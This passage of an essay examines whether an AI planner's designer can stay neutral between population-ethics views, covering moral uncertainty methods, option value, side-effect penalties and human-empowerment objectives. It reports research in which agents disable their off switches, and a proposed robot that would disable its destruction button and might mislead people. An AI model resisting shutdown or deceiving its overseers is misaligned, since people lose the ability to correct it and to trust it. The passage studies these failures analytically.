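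The regress remains, though, because the voters in this model never vote on *S*. Barbera and Jackson mention in a footnote that a further rule could govern changes to the pair, and so on. They also say they want to explain which constitutions last, not which are better.

### A filter, and a weak one

Self-endorsement works best as a filter. When a procedure selects a rival, Lewis is right that anyone who trusts it has a reason to abandon it, and a designer should at least find out why. Sometimes the explanation is harmless. A planner that proves everything it acts on cannot prove that its own proof system is sound, even if its axioms are true, and majority rule can lose a vote because the voters' preferences form a cycle. An inconsistent proof system and a dictatorship both pass the test, but it would be a mistake to prefer them for that reason.

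A procedure's endorsement of itself does very little to justify it, since bad procedures endorse themselves almost as often as good ones. Suppose a designer thinks a procedure is as likely to be good as bad, that 95% of good procedures endorse themselves, and that 90% of bad ones do. Her confidence that the procedure is good should rise from 50% to about 51% if it endorses itself, and fall to 33% if it doesn't. These figures are invented, but whenever self-endorsement is easy, its absence will shift her confidence much more than its presence.

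A procedure's support for itself counts for more when there are other reasons to trust the procedure. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that the Bible is the word of God because the Bible says so. He thinks this claim would be worth considering if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry and had been right about everything else. In population ethics, the designer has no comparable record of correct answers by which to judge a procedure. A procedure that leads to the addition view and one that leads to its rival may both pass every test of self-endorsement, so she will need some other reason to choose between them.

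## Spreading weight over rival theories and procedures

A designer who cannot choose between the addition view and the person-affecting view could give each some weight, so that the planner acts on a mixture of the two. She could also give some weight to each of the procedures that lead to these views.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this approach for people who don't know which moral theory is true. They start from a case of uncertainty about facts. A doctor has a patient who is equally likely to have either of two diseases. Two drugs would each cure one disease but kill a patient who had the other, while a third would almost completely cure either. The doctor should obviously prescribe the third drug, even though it is certain not to be the best one for this patient. MacAskill and his co-authors think that uncertainty about morality calls for similar caution.

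### Adding up scores

Their main rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If *p_i* is the weight on theory *i* and *CW_i*(*A*) is the score that theory *i* gives option *A*, then the expected choiceworthiness of *A* is

*p_1* *CW_1*(*A*) + *p_2* *CW_2*(*A*) + …

The table shows the total welfare, in billions, that counts under each view for the small plan, the large plan and the earlier compromise with ten billion newcomers.

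| Plan | Addition view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 | 800 |
| Compromise | 1,395 | 795 |
| Large | 3,180 | 780 |

With equal weights, the expected scores are 800, 1,095 and 1,980, so the large plan wins. It keeps winning as long as the addition view has a weight of more than 1 in 120, because 2,380 billion is at stake on that view and only 20 billion on its rival. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this weakness fanaticism, meaning that a theory with enormous stakes can control the decision even if hardly anyone believes it.

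The calculation also assumes that a point on one view's scale is worth a point on the other's. Multiplying all the person-affecting scores by 1,000 would not change any comparison within that view, but the small plan would then win unless the addition view had a weight above 89%. Neither view requires using the same unit of welfare for both, though doing so seems natural.

MacAskill and colleagues show how much the choice of scale matters by comparing a theory that ranks populations by total welfare with one that ranks them by average welfare. If the designer matches the two scales in a world with one inhabitant, the total theory determines almost every real decision, since real decisions involve billions of people. If she matches them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory does. Either choice therefore favors one theory. MacAskill and colleagues think some theories share a scale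 but others probably don't.

### An equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed comparing theories that lack a common scale by treating their best options as equally good and their worst as equally bad. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this favours theories that sort everything into right and wrong. They imagine someone with 1% confidence that lying is absolutely forbidden and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Lockhart's rule makes a lie as bad as that outcome, so she must not lie to a murderer to save her family.

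They want equally likely theories to have an "equal say", so they prefer to equalise variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. To do this, they subtract the mean from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A theory that scored every option the same would have no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. For a given set of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

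For the planner's three options, the two views' adjusted scores are exact opposites. The large plan gets 1.37 on the addition view and −1.37 on its rival, the compromise gets −0.39 and 0.39, and the small plan gets −0.98 and 0.98. With equal weights, all three plans tie, which looks neutral.

The disastrous plan, which lowers each of the original ten billion people to a level of 10 and adds nobody, scores 100 on both views. Including it greatly widens the spread of the person-affecting scores, which used to lie close together, so the gap between the small and large plans on that view shrinks to 0.07 standard deviations. On the addition view the gap is still 2.08. The large plan now wins whenever the addition view has a weight above about 3%, although the only change is an extra option that both views reject.

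Counting one option as two can also change a theory's variance. MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. But someone has to assign the sizes. If the disastrous plan's size is close to zero, the other three plans still nearly tie, and if it is a quarter of the total, the large plan wins easily.

The designer could calculate the variance over every conceivable option instead of only the planner's current ones, but MacAskill and his co-authors doubt that this is possible in practice. They tentatively prefer to count only the available options, and accept that removing a losing option can then change the winner.

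### A parliament of theories

The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006, replaces the common scale with bargaining. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its weight. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the planner does what they decide. The addition view would have delegates even though the forty billion possible people cannot vote.

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise, but they leave many of its rules open. Suppose the addition view has 60 delegates and the person-affecting view has 40. If the plan with the most votes wins, the 60 can pass the large plan and have no reason to bargain.

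Newberry and Ord's preferred rule gives each plan a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Without a deal, the addition delegates can expect 60% of the gain they want on average, and their opponents can expect to avoid 40% of the loss they fear. Both sides would do better with a thriftier expansion, in which the original ten billion live at 79.8 and forty billion newcomers live at 50. This plan secures about 84% of the gain and avoids 90% of the loss. (To prevent a fringe option from winning by luck, Newberry and Ord would let the delegates believe in the lottery but then simply choose the plan with the most votes.)

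The delegates can agree on the thrifty plan only if the rules let them propose it. The designer must also decide how often the parliament meets. If it settles everything in a single session, the delegates can give way on a minor issue in return for support on a major one, but nobody could work out the result. Taking decisions one at a time rules out such trades. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. The delegates can't settle on a voting rule by voting, since several rules can each select themselves.

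### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

A designer may also be unsure whether to use expected choiceworthiness or a parliament. She could give each method some weight, but then she needs a way to combine them, and she may be unsure about that too. This is the regress argument again, with levels of uncertainty in place of levels of revision.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe about it. If uncertainty about morality called for a special rule, uncertainty about that rule would call for another, so he sees no reason to adopt even the first. He also thinks that good people care about things like helping the needy and keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both.

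Tarsney (2019) shows in *Metanormative Regress* how demanding Weatherson's position is. On his view, if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for you than any other diet, you ought to eat it, even if good arguments have convinced you that it is almost certainly a serious wrong. Whether or not this is correct, the designer can't program the planner to follow the true view of population unless she or the planner can find out which view that is.

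Tarsney agrees with Weatherson that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe in it, but he places that rule at the second level. He chooses the enkratic principle, which roughly requires people to choose in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. The planner's weights would then still affect what it ought to do, but doubts about the principle would not.

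MacAskill and his co-authors suggest going up the levels until you reach one where you have no doubts, and following the rule you find there. They point out that someone can be capable of uncertainty at any given level without being capable of it at every level at once, and they think human minds are too limited to be uncertain at every level. A machine might not have this limit, because it could store one set of weights and apply it at every level. They also accept that every theory must impose some rule on people who reject it. Even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" applies to people who think they should do something else.

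### When the levels converge

Doubt may also continue through every level but make less and less difference. Andrew Sepielli hoped that each step up would rule out at least one option until the choice was clear. Trammell (2021) proves in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* that an option's scores can instead converge on a single value, though they may never reach it.

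A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how this can work. Procedure A scores the large plan at 10 and procedure B scores it at 0. Each procedure then re-scores the plan by averaging the two scores. A gives weights of 0.7 to its own score and 0.3 to B's, while B gives 0.4 to A's score and 0.6 to its own:

- A's new score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.
- B's new score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

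Repeating the step gives 6.1 and 5.2, then 5.83 and 5.56. The gap shrinks by 70% each time, and both scores converge on about 5.71. In general, if A gives weight *a* to B's score and B gives weight *b* to A's, the limit is

(*b* × A's first score + *a* × B's first score) / (*a* + *b*)

The regress is harmless here, but its limit depends on the weights. If B gave A's score a weight of only 0.1, the limit would be 2.5. If both procedures scored the small plan at 4, the planner would choose the large plan under the original weights and the small plan under the new ones.

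Trammell's theorem covers many rules besides averaging, as long as there are finitely many of them and they meet these conditions:

- Scores are on a common numerical scale at every level, and differences between them are meaningful.
- Every rule gives a score to every option in all circumstances.
- Small changes in the scores a rule receives produce only small changes in the scores it gives.
- The correct rule is the same at every level.
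- When the rules at some level disagree about an option, its final score lies strictly between their highest and lowest scores.

He can drop the third and fourth conditions if the levels continue beyond all the finite ones.

The last condition excludes what Trammell calls stubborn rules, such as scoring an option by its worst possible result. In one of his examples, an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, and the alternative is certain to be worth 0.0001. The worst-case rule has a weight of only 1% at each level, but applying it repeatedly lowers the first act's score towards 0, so the alternative ends up with the higher score. If a best-case rule also has some weight, the scores never converge. Trammell admits that he can't fully rule out stubborn theories, and a designer who shares his doubts can't rely on the theorem to end the regress.

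### Taking the weights from other people

The designer might avoid choosing the weights herself by asking the public how plausible they find each view. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's judgments moves the moral choice elsewhere without removing it. Someone still has to decide whose judgments count, how to measure them and which procedure to use to combine them.

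Much depends on how rival theories and procedures are combined. For example, software might have to decide whether to censor a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing the picture has one point in its favour because it protects children, while keeping it has two because the picture is in the public domain and historically important. Each choice also has a point against it. A rule that requires two favourable points allows only keeping the picture, while a rule that treats any unfavourable point as a veto allows neither choice.

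A survey for the planner would raise similar problems. The designer could count everyone equally, give more weight to people who feel strongly, or ask only those who have studied population ethics. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state these choices openly and let others challenge them, but they don't conclude that designers should stop consulting people.

### Less partisan than a single theory

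A mixture of theories can be less partisan than any theory in it, even if it isn't neutral. If the planner acted on either view alone, it would give the other side nothing it wanted. With a mixture, it can choose the thrifty expansion, which is neither side's first choice but gives both most of what they want.

The exact weights may not matter much either. If the designer uses Lockhart's scale for the small, large, compromise and thrifty plans, the thrifty one has the highest expected score whenever the addition view's weight is between about 11% and 85%. So people who disagree about the weights could still agree on the plan. But they would also have to agree on the scale, because with the original welfare totals, the large plan beats the thrifty one once the addition view's weight exceeds 4.5%.

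A mixture can't be fair to views it leaves out. Some people believe it is wrong to create anyone, however happy that person's life would be. If the designer gives their view no weight, the thrifty plan still creates forty billion people, as many as if the designer had followed the addition view alone.

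## Keeping options open: reversibility and option value

A planner that mixes the two views of population still has to pick a plan. Its designer might prefer the planner to avoid any irreversible step, so that people who know more can choose later. This design is meant to preserve the option set, meaning the outcomes that a person or system can still bring about from a given state. It seems to favour neither view, because it only postpones the choice between them.

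### When waiting is worth paying for

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that comparing expected costs and benefits leaves out the value of waiting when a decision is irreversible and people will learn more later. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to logging. They can't undo the logging, but if they wait, they may learn what the forest is worth and can still log it afterwards. Economists call the value of this chance to learn quasi-option value.

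Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example with simple numbers. A project costs 1 and is equally likely to bring in 4 or nothing, so starting now is worth 1 on average. Someone who waits one period finds out which it will be and goes ahead only if the answer is 4. If gains in the next period count for *β* times as much as gains now, waiting is worth

½ × *β* × (4 − 1) = 1.5*β*

Waiting is therefore better when *β* is above 2/3. With *β* = 0.9, it is worth 1.35. The project would still be worth 0.9 if the decider put it off and learned nothing, so the quasi-option value is the other 0.45. In general, if *a* is the later payoff from going ahead and *b* is the later payoff from holding back,

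quasi-option value = E[max(*a*, *b*)] − max(E[*a*], E[*b*])

where E means the expected value. The first term is for someone who learns before choosing, and the second is for someone who has to choose on averages. As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out, postponing has this value only because the decider learns something by waiting.

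Now suppose the thousand-year planner knows only that new settlements have an even chance of working. The forty billion newcomers would live at 60 if the settlements worked and at −20 if they failed. On the addition view, expanding now would either gain 2,380 billion points over the small plan or lose 820 billion, for an average gain of 780 billion. The planner could instead run a trial for a century, which would reduce any gain from expanding by a tenth. It would then expand only if the trial succeeded, for an average gain of 0.9 × ½ × 2,380 = 1,071 billion, so it should wait.

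On the simplest person-affecting view, the original ten billion people lose 20 billion points from expansion whether or not the settlements work. No trial result could make expansion worthwhile, so the quasi-option value is zero, compared with 369 billion on the addition view. The planner can't work out what its options are worth without a view about population, and it won't learn from the trial which view is right.

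OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes the same pattern in a study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified more conservation, but the decision depended much more on how to value the forest.

### Every choice closes something off

A strict rule against irreversible acts wouldn't spare the designer these calculations, because it would forbid both expanding and waiting. Sunstein observes that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The planner can't undo the creation of forty billion people, but it can't undo a century of waiting either, because the people who would have lived in that century will never live.

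Sunstein thinks irreversibility calls for special caution only when a change is for the worse and large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special caution, while losing a large forest full of wildlife does. To apply his standard, the planner would have to know which losses are serious. The two sides disagree about this, since a century without newcomers is an enormous loss on the addition view and no loss on its rival.

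Sometimes every option also risks serious, irreversible losses, so irreversibility alone can't settle the decision. Efforts to limit climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries lasting risks, and nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions. Sunstein still thinks the dangers of warming justify more spending, but he reaches that view by comparing the size and likelihood of the losses.

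Some losses also differ in kind. People who want to save a species don't think money or a different species would make up for losing it. A planner that only counted its options could let the last tigers die, gain a new industrial process, and might end up with the same count.

### Penalties for lost options

AI researchers took up the idea because a machine may do damage that its instructions don't cover. A robot told to cross a room might break a vase on the way. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, describes the hope that keeping a machine able to pursue the right goal is easier than making sure it learns that goal. If so, the designer wouldn't have to say what the right goal is.

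Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward an agent gets for its task:

total reward = task reward − *c* × *d*

The number *c* sets how strict the penalty is, and *d* measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world. Let *x* be the current state and *b* a baseline state for comparison. *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent is already in state *s*, 0 if it can never get there from *x*, and usually something in between that shrinks with the number of steps required. With *N* possible states,

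*d* = (1/*N*) × the sum over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

Suppose a world has ten states, and a vase is intact in six of them. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state, breaking the vase puts those six out of reach and gives a penalty of 0.6. A simpler penalty that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

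The designer has to choose the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show problems with two choices. When they used the starting state, an agent in a simulated restaurant took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating it would have closed off options. When they instead used the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, which restored the default outcome.

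Their preferred baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing for just the current step. It avoids both problems in their tests, but "nothing" is hard to define. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it. The planner would not be penalized for doing nothing, so this baseline favours the small plan if no expansion happens unless the planner acts.

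Values also enter through the weights. The formula gives every state a weight of 1/*N*, as if each were equally worth keeping within reach. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often care much more about some states than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

How a planner's states describe the world determines which options it counts, even before anyone sets weights. If the states record only how many people exist and how happy they are, the planner can flatten a forest without losing any options. If they record the position of every air molecule, almost all the options it counts will concern air.

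### Goals instead of states

Attainable utility preservation, a closely related method, asks what goals an agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Let *Q_i*(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best to achieve that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

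penalty = the sum over all *i* of |*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)|

scale = the sum over all *i* of *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)

adjusted reward = task reward − *λ* × penalty / scale

For example, suppose an agent that does nothing could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals, and some action would change these scores to 4 and 11. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 20. If *λ* = 0.67, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.77.

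The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue almost every goal. In Turner and colleagues' experiments on small grids, an agent with the full penalty left its off switch alone and passed the other four tests, while a version penalised only for losses disabled the switch.

The researchers drew the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. They suggest that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve many others, including the correct one, so the designer needn't know which goal is correct. But the designer still chooses the baseline, the value of *λ*, and the description of the world from which the goals are drawn. That description matters because preserving the ability to achieve random goals about air molecules would protect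 little that people care about.

### Shah's three-way conflict

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that it is hard to design an impact measure (a penalty of this general kind) that is independent of human values, prevents every catastrophic plan, and still leaves the AI able to do useful things. Any two of these are easier to achieve. For example, a penalty that blocks every departure from inaction is independent of values and prevents every catastrophic plan, but the AI never does anything. If the designer relaxes the penalty enough to allow useful changes, it needs some way to distinguish them from harmful changes of the same size.

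Shah has said he believes no measure can have all three properties, but he has not proved it. He asks anyone who proposes a measure to explain how it avoids the conflict. Turner replied that people had wrongly thought several earlier problems with impact measures could not be solved, and that it is easy to confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it".

Krakovna later came to a similar view. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she said that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of values. One of her examples, from Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but it might if the water is special, and the robot can't know that without knowing something about what people want. She doesn't think the loss of independence is very important, since designers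 can put human preferences into the description of the world or the weights. But it matters a great deal to a designer who wants neutrality, because the description or the weights could then include a view about population.

### The SafeLife experiment

The best evidence against Shah's claim comes from a much harder test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

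The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of the game. They used these images to train an encoder, a neural network that compressed each image into a single number. The researchers used this number as the only auxiliary reward, so nobody picked the auxiliary goal by hand. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations, and then trained on its real task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. The table compares its results with those of an agent that had the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

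| Task | Side effects (no penalty = 100%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | higher |
| The same, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| The same, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

In a separate set of runs on the first task, the penalty cut side effects only to just over half, with 98% of the reward. This is still a good result for a method that had no information about green cells, and it counts against the idea that a penalty must include information about people's values to do any good. It doesn't refute Shah, who would call the measure safe only if it prevented every catastrophe.

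Using the encoder was also a choice, even though nobody chose its output. The researchers tested an alternative in which the auxiliary reward was a random combination of the pixels in a simplified image. This reward cut side effects by 48% on the task with yellow cells but made little difference on the others. So the encoder probably helped by picking up regularities in the images that happened to be related to the patterns the researchers wanted to protect. The same encoder might miss the most valuable things in a world where they are hard to see.

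Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. When they raised *λ* far enough, the agent stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions and automatically adjusts *λ*, the strength of the penalty, while the system runs. This gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes will occur in the long run. The guarantee is useful in practice to designers who can say which outcomes are undesirable, but the planner's designer wanted to avoid saying whether forty billion extra people would be undesirable.

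### Who will use the options

Even a perfect measure of options would not settle whether it is good to keep them. In Traeger's model, the decision-maker has the same values in both periods and knows more in the second. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states that, in general, delay is better only if we expect a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

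Sunstein notes that future generations will almost certainly be richer and more knowledgeable than we are. The introductory guide *Option value* reports that people have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk, including the risk of human extinction. If humanity survives, later generations can still decide what sort of future to create, or whether to expand at all.

Those most worried about future suffering often reject this argument. They doubt that the people or machines in charge later will use their options well, and they point out that the worst futures are likely to be those in which the powerful could stop the suffering but don't care enough to do it.

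Keeping an option open is a bet, like deferring to reflection, and it depends on how likely later deciders are to use the option well. That probability has to be above 50% if the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, and above about 91% if the loss is ten times as large. The two sides may disagree about the probability, which is partly a matter of evidence. They also disagree about how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering, which is another contested question.

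People sometimes pay to give up flexibility because they don't trust their later choices. Sunstein calls the benefit "precommitment value" and mentions Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. A constitution similarly limits what later majorities can do. A designer who expected the public to become careless about miserable lives might want this kind of lock-in, with the planner permanently ruling out some kinds of expansion.

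The planner's choice also affects who decides later. If it waits a century and then holds a vote, the voters will be the descendants of the original ten billion. If it expands first, most of the voters will be newcomers, who are likely to think it was good to create them. In both cases the people alive at the time make the next decision, but the two groups will probably decide differently.

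## Measuring freedom and human power without judging goals

A designer who wants people to use their options as they see fit needs to know how much choice each plan would leave them. Counting the options seems the fairest measure, since it doesn't judge what anyone does with them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to count:

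- No choice: any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom.
- Some choice: adding a second option to a single one increases freedom.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, does not change how the sets compare.

Suppose one town has a school and a hospital, and another has a library and a park. By the first axiom, a school alone offers as much freedom as a library alone, so by independence, a school and a hospital offer as much as a library and a hospital. Likewise, a hospital alone offers as much as a park alone, so a library and a hospital offer as much as a library and a park. The two towns therefore offer equal freedom. Similar swaps show that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and by the second axiom, larger sets offer more than smaller ones.

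Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a naive principle. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result to the first axiom. If an extra option may also leave freedom unchanged, the only possible ranking other than counting treats all sets as equally free. Also dropping the part of independence about removing options allows rankings that count options up to some maximum, such as five, and ignore the rest. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. The first axiom implies that someone who can only go to prison is as free as someone who can only go to university, even though the axiom sounds impartial.

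Counting options also goes wrong when the options are nearly identical. A traveller who can choose between a red car and a blue car gets the same score as one who can choose between a red car and a train. The thousand-year planner could therefore double people's measured freedom to travel by offering every trip in two colours of spacecraft.

### Whose preferences to use

The economist Amartya Sen objected that a person's freedom also depends on what she values. Three jobs that a graduate would hate and three that she would love give her the same number of options, but the second set is clearly a better opportunity. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, list Sen among the writers who wanted to measure freedom using the person's own preferences.

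Relying on those preferences alone creates the opposite problem. Foster imagines a graduate called Jill whose favourite job is civil engineering. If we judge a set of options only by its best one, Jill has as much freedom when civil engineering is the only job open to her as when she can choose any job.

Other economists use many preferences at once. They call an option essential if at least one preference on an agreed list ranks it best. The list might include every preference a reasonable person could have, but then someone has to decide whether a reasonable person could prefer a future with forty billion extra people, or one without them. If the list includes every possible preference, every option is essential, so counting the essential options is the same as counting all of them.

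Puppe and Xu's own rule combines the options from two sets, finds the essential ones, and prefers the set that contains more of them. They show that the resulting rankings can be circular. For example, suppose everyone on the list prefers a good hospital to any of three poor clinics, but people disagree about how a library and a pool compare with medical care. The three clinics beat the library and pool by three essential options to two. The library and pool beat the hospital by two to one. The hospital then beats the clinics by one to zero, because nobody would choose a clinic when the hospital is available.

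### Weights for features

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, deal with near-duplicates by valuing the features that options have. Let *λ_f* be the weight of feature *f*. The diversity of a set *S* is

*v*(*S*) = the sum of *λ_f* over every feature *f* that at least one member of *S* has

Each feature counts only once, so a second red car adds nothing and a blue one adds only the value of being blue.

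Nehring and Puppe's handbook chapter *Diversity* uses the example of whales, rhinos and sharks. To illustrate with made-up weights, suppose each species is worth 10 on its own, and being a mammal accounts for 4 of that for both whales and rhinos. Whales and rhinos are then worth 16 together, because the shared 4 counts only once, while whales and sharks are worth 20. But if living in the ocean also accounts for 5 of the value of both whales and sharks, that pair is worth only 15, and whales and rhinos become the more diverse pair.

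The weights can be hard to set. Any group of options might share a feature that the others lack, so ten options could need up to 1,023 weights. Comparing the options in pairs would take at most 90 judgments, but Nehring and Puppe prove that this is enough only if the relevant features overlap in fairly simple ways. They also cite an argument that measuring diversity presupposes some kind of value judgment.

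The planner's designer would have to make such a judgment about population. Compared with the small plan, the thrifty expansion adds forty billion people and leaves the original ten billion almost as well off. On the person-affecting view, the two plans are nearly the same, so there is little point in keeping both available, but on the addition view they are among the most different options possible.

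### Empowerment in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure borrowed from the theory of communication. Channel capacity is the greatest amount of information that a sender can reliably get through a noisy line. They treated an agent's actions as the message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. An agent's empowerment is then

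the maximum of *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*), over all ways of choosing the action *A*

Here *H*(*S′*) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

A person in a room with eight distinguishable chairs can bring about eight states by choosing where to sit, and so has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A person at a junction where one road leads to a school and the other to a hospital has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A machine that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the room. But if its model of the world recorded only that the person was seated, all eight chairs would lead to the same state. The room would then give log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the machine would choose the junction.

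Empowerment improves on counting by taking reliability into account. If each road led to the wrong place 10% of the time, the junction would give only about 0.53 bits. But near-duplicates are still a problem, and the solution is still to decide which differences matter.

### An objective built on possible goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) make probably the most explicit attempt to design an AI objective that doesn't depend on what people want. They object that Klyubin's measure ignores human error and has no clear connection with people's ability to attain goals. They measure what people can achieve, unlike the reachability and attainable-utility penalties, which are based on what the machine can still do.

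Their AI system, which they call a robot, models the world and how each person would behave if they had a given goal, but it forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have. Heitzig and Potham give three reasons for this in an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025): people's preferences change, their behaviour is compatible with more than one set of preferences, and any prediction of what they want is uncertain.

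A goal, in this system, is a set of states of the world in which the robot considers the goal attained. The designer supplies a list of possible goals for each person, and the only condition is that every state must belong to at least one goal. For each goal *g*, the robot calculates a capability *C*(*g*) between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced by a factor *γ_h* for every step it takes. The person's power, in bits, is

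*I* = log₂ of the sum over all goals *g* of *C*(*g*)^*ζ*

The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, so the formula favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham suggest *ζ* = 2. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose among four goals, with a 50% chance of attaining whichever they choose, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

They derive this formula from a list of axioms. The most relevant one here, which they call neutrality, requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals the person can attain with each level of capability. If Jill's chance of curing a disease were swapped with her chance of completing a bottle-cap collection, her power would stay the same.

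This axiom has much the same effect as Pattanaik and Xu's first one, and the same weakness. If sitting in each of the eight chairs is a separate goal, the room again gives 3 bits, but if "seated" is one goal, it gives none. The condition on the list of goals doesn't help, because it would be satisfied even by a list whose only goal is that the world be in any state at all. With that list, everyone would always have 0 bits, and the robot would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

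Heitzig and Potham warn that a list of goals can distort the measure, or let someone manipulate it, if some goals come in many more versions than others or are much broader. One remedy they consider is to make every state of the world a goal, which would leave no separate list to tamper with. But the result would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states, which they name as another possible problem.

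### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's likely behaviour in small mathematical models. It would limit how many options it gives people, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In one model, the best number of options is about (*e^β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), where a higher *β* means the person chooses more accurately. With *β* = 3 and *ζ* = 2, this is about 19. In another model, if a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks them to confirm an order once before it obeys.

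Other results are more controversial. The robot would usually disable a button that would destroy it, since permanently losing its help would reduce people's power. It would generally leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to use the button too often or to lose too much power while it was paused. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them coordinate.

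Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they happen only when they increase total human power as the formula measures it. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself, or that people should always be able to destroy a machine, would still find them undesirable. The objective ranks power above honesty, even though it doesn't judge people's goals.

### Combining different people's power

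The robot also needs to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham define the total power of everyone at a given time as

*P* = −log₂ of the sum over all people of 2^(−*ξI*)

The number *ξ* sets the aversion to inequality. A person with little power contributes a large term to the sum, which lowers *P*, while a very powerful person contributes almost nothing. To cover the future, the robot combines the values of *P* at the present time *t* and each later time *u*:

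*L* = −log₂ E[(the sum over times *u* of *γ_r*^(*u* − *t*) × 2^(−*ηP_u*))^*ρ*]

The robot usually chooses actions that lead to a higher *L*. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to maximise *L* strictly, because the formula will almost certainly leave out some important aspects of power.

They describe six of the numbers in these formulas as normative. The table shows what each one does and includes a seventh number, *β_r*, which controls how strictly the robot maximises.

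| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| *γ_h* | Goals that take longer count for more |
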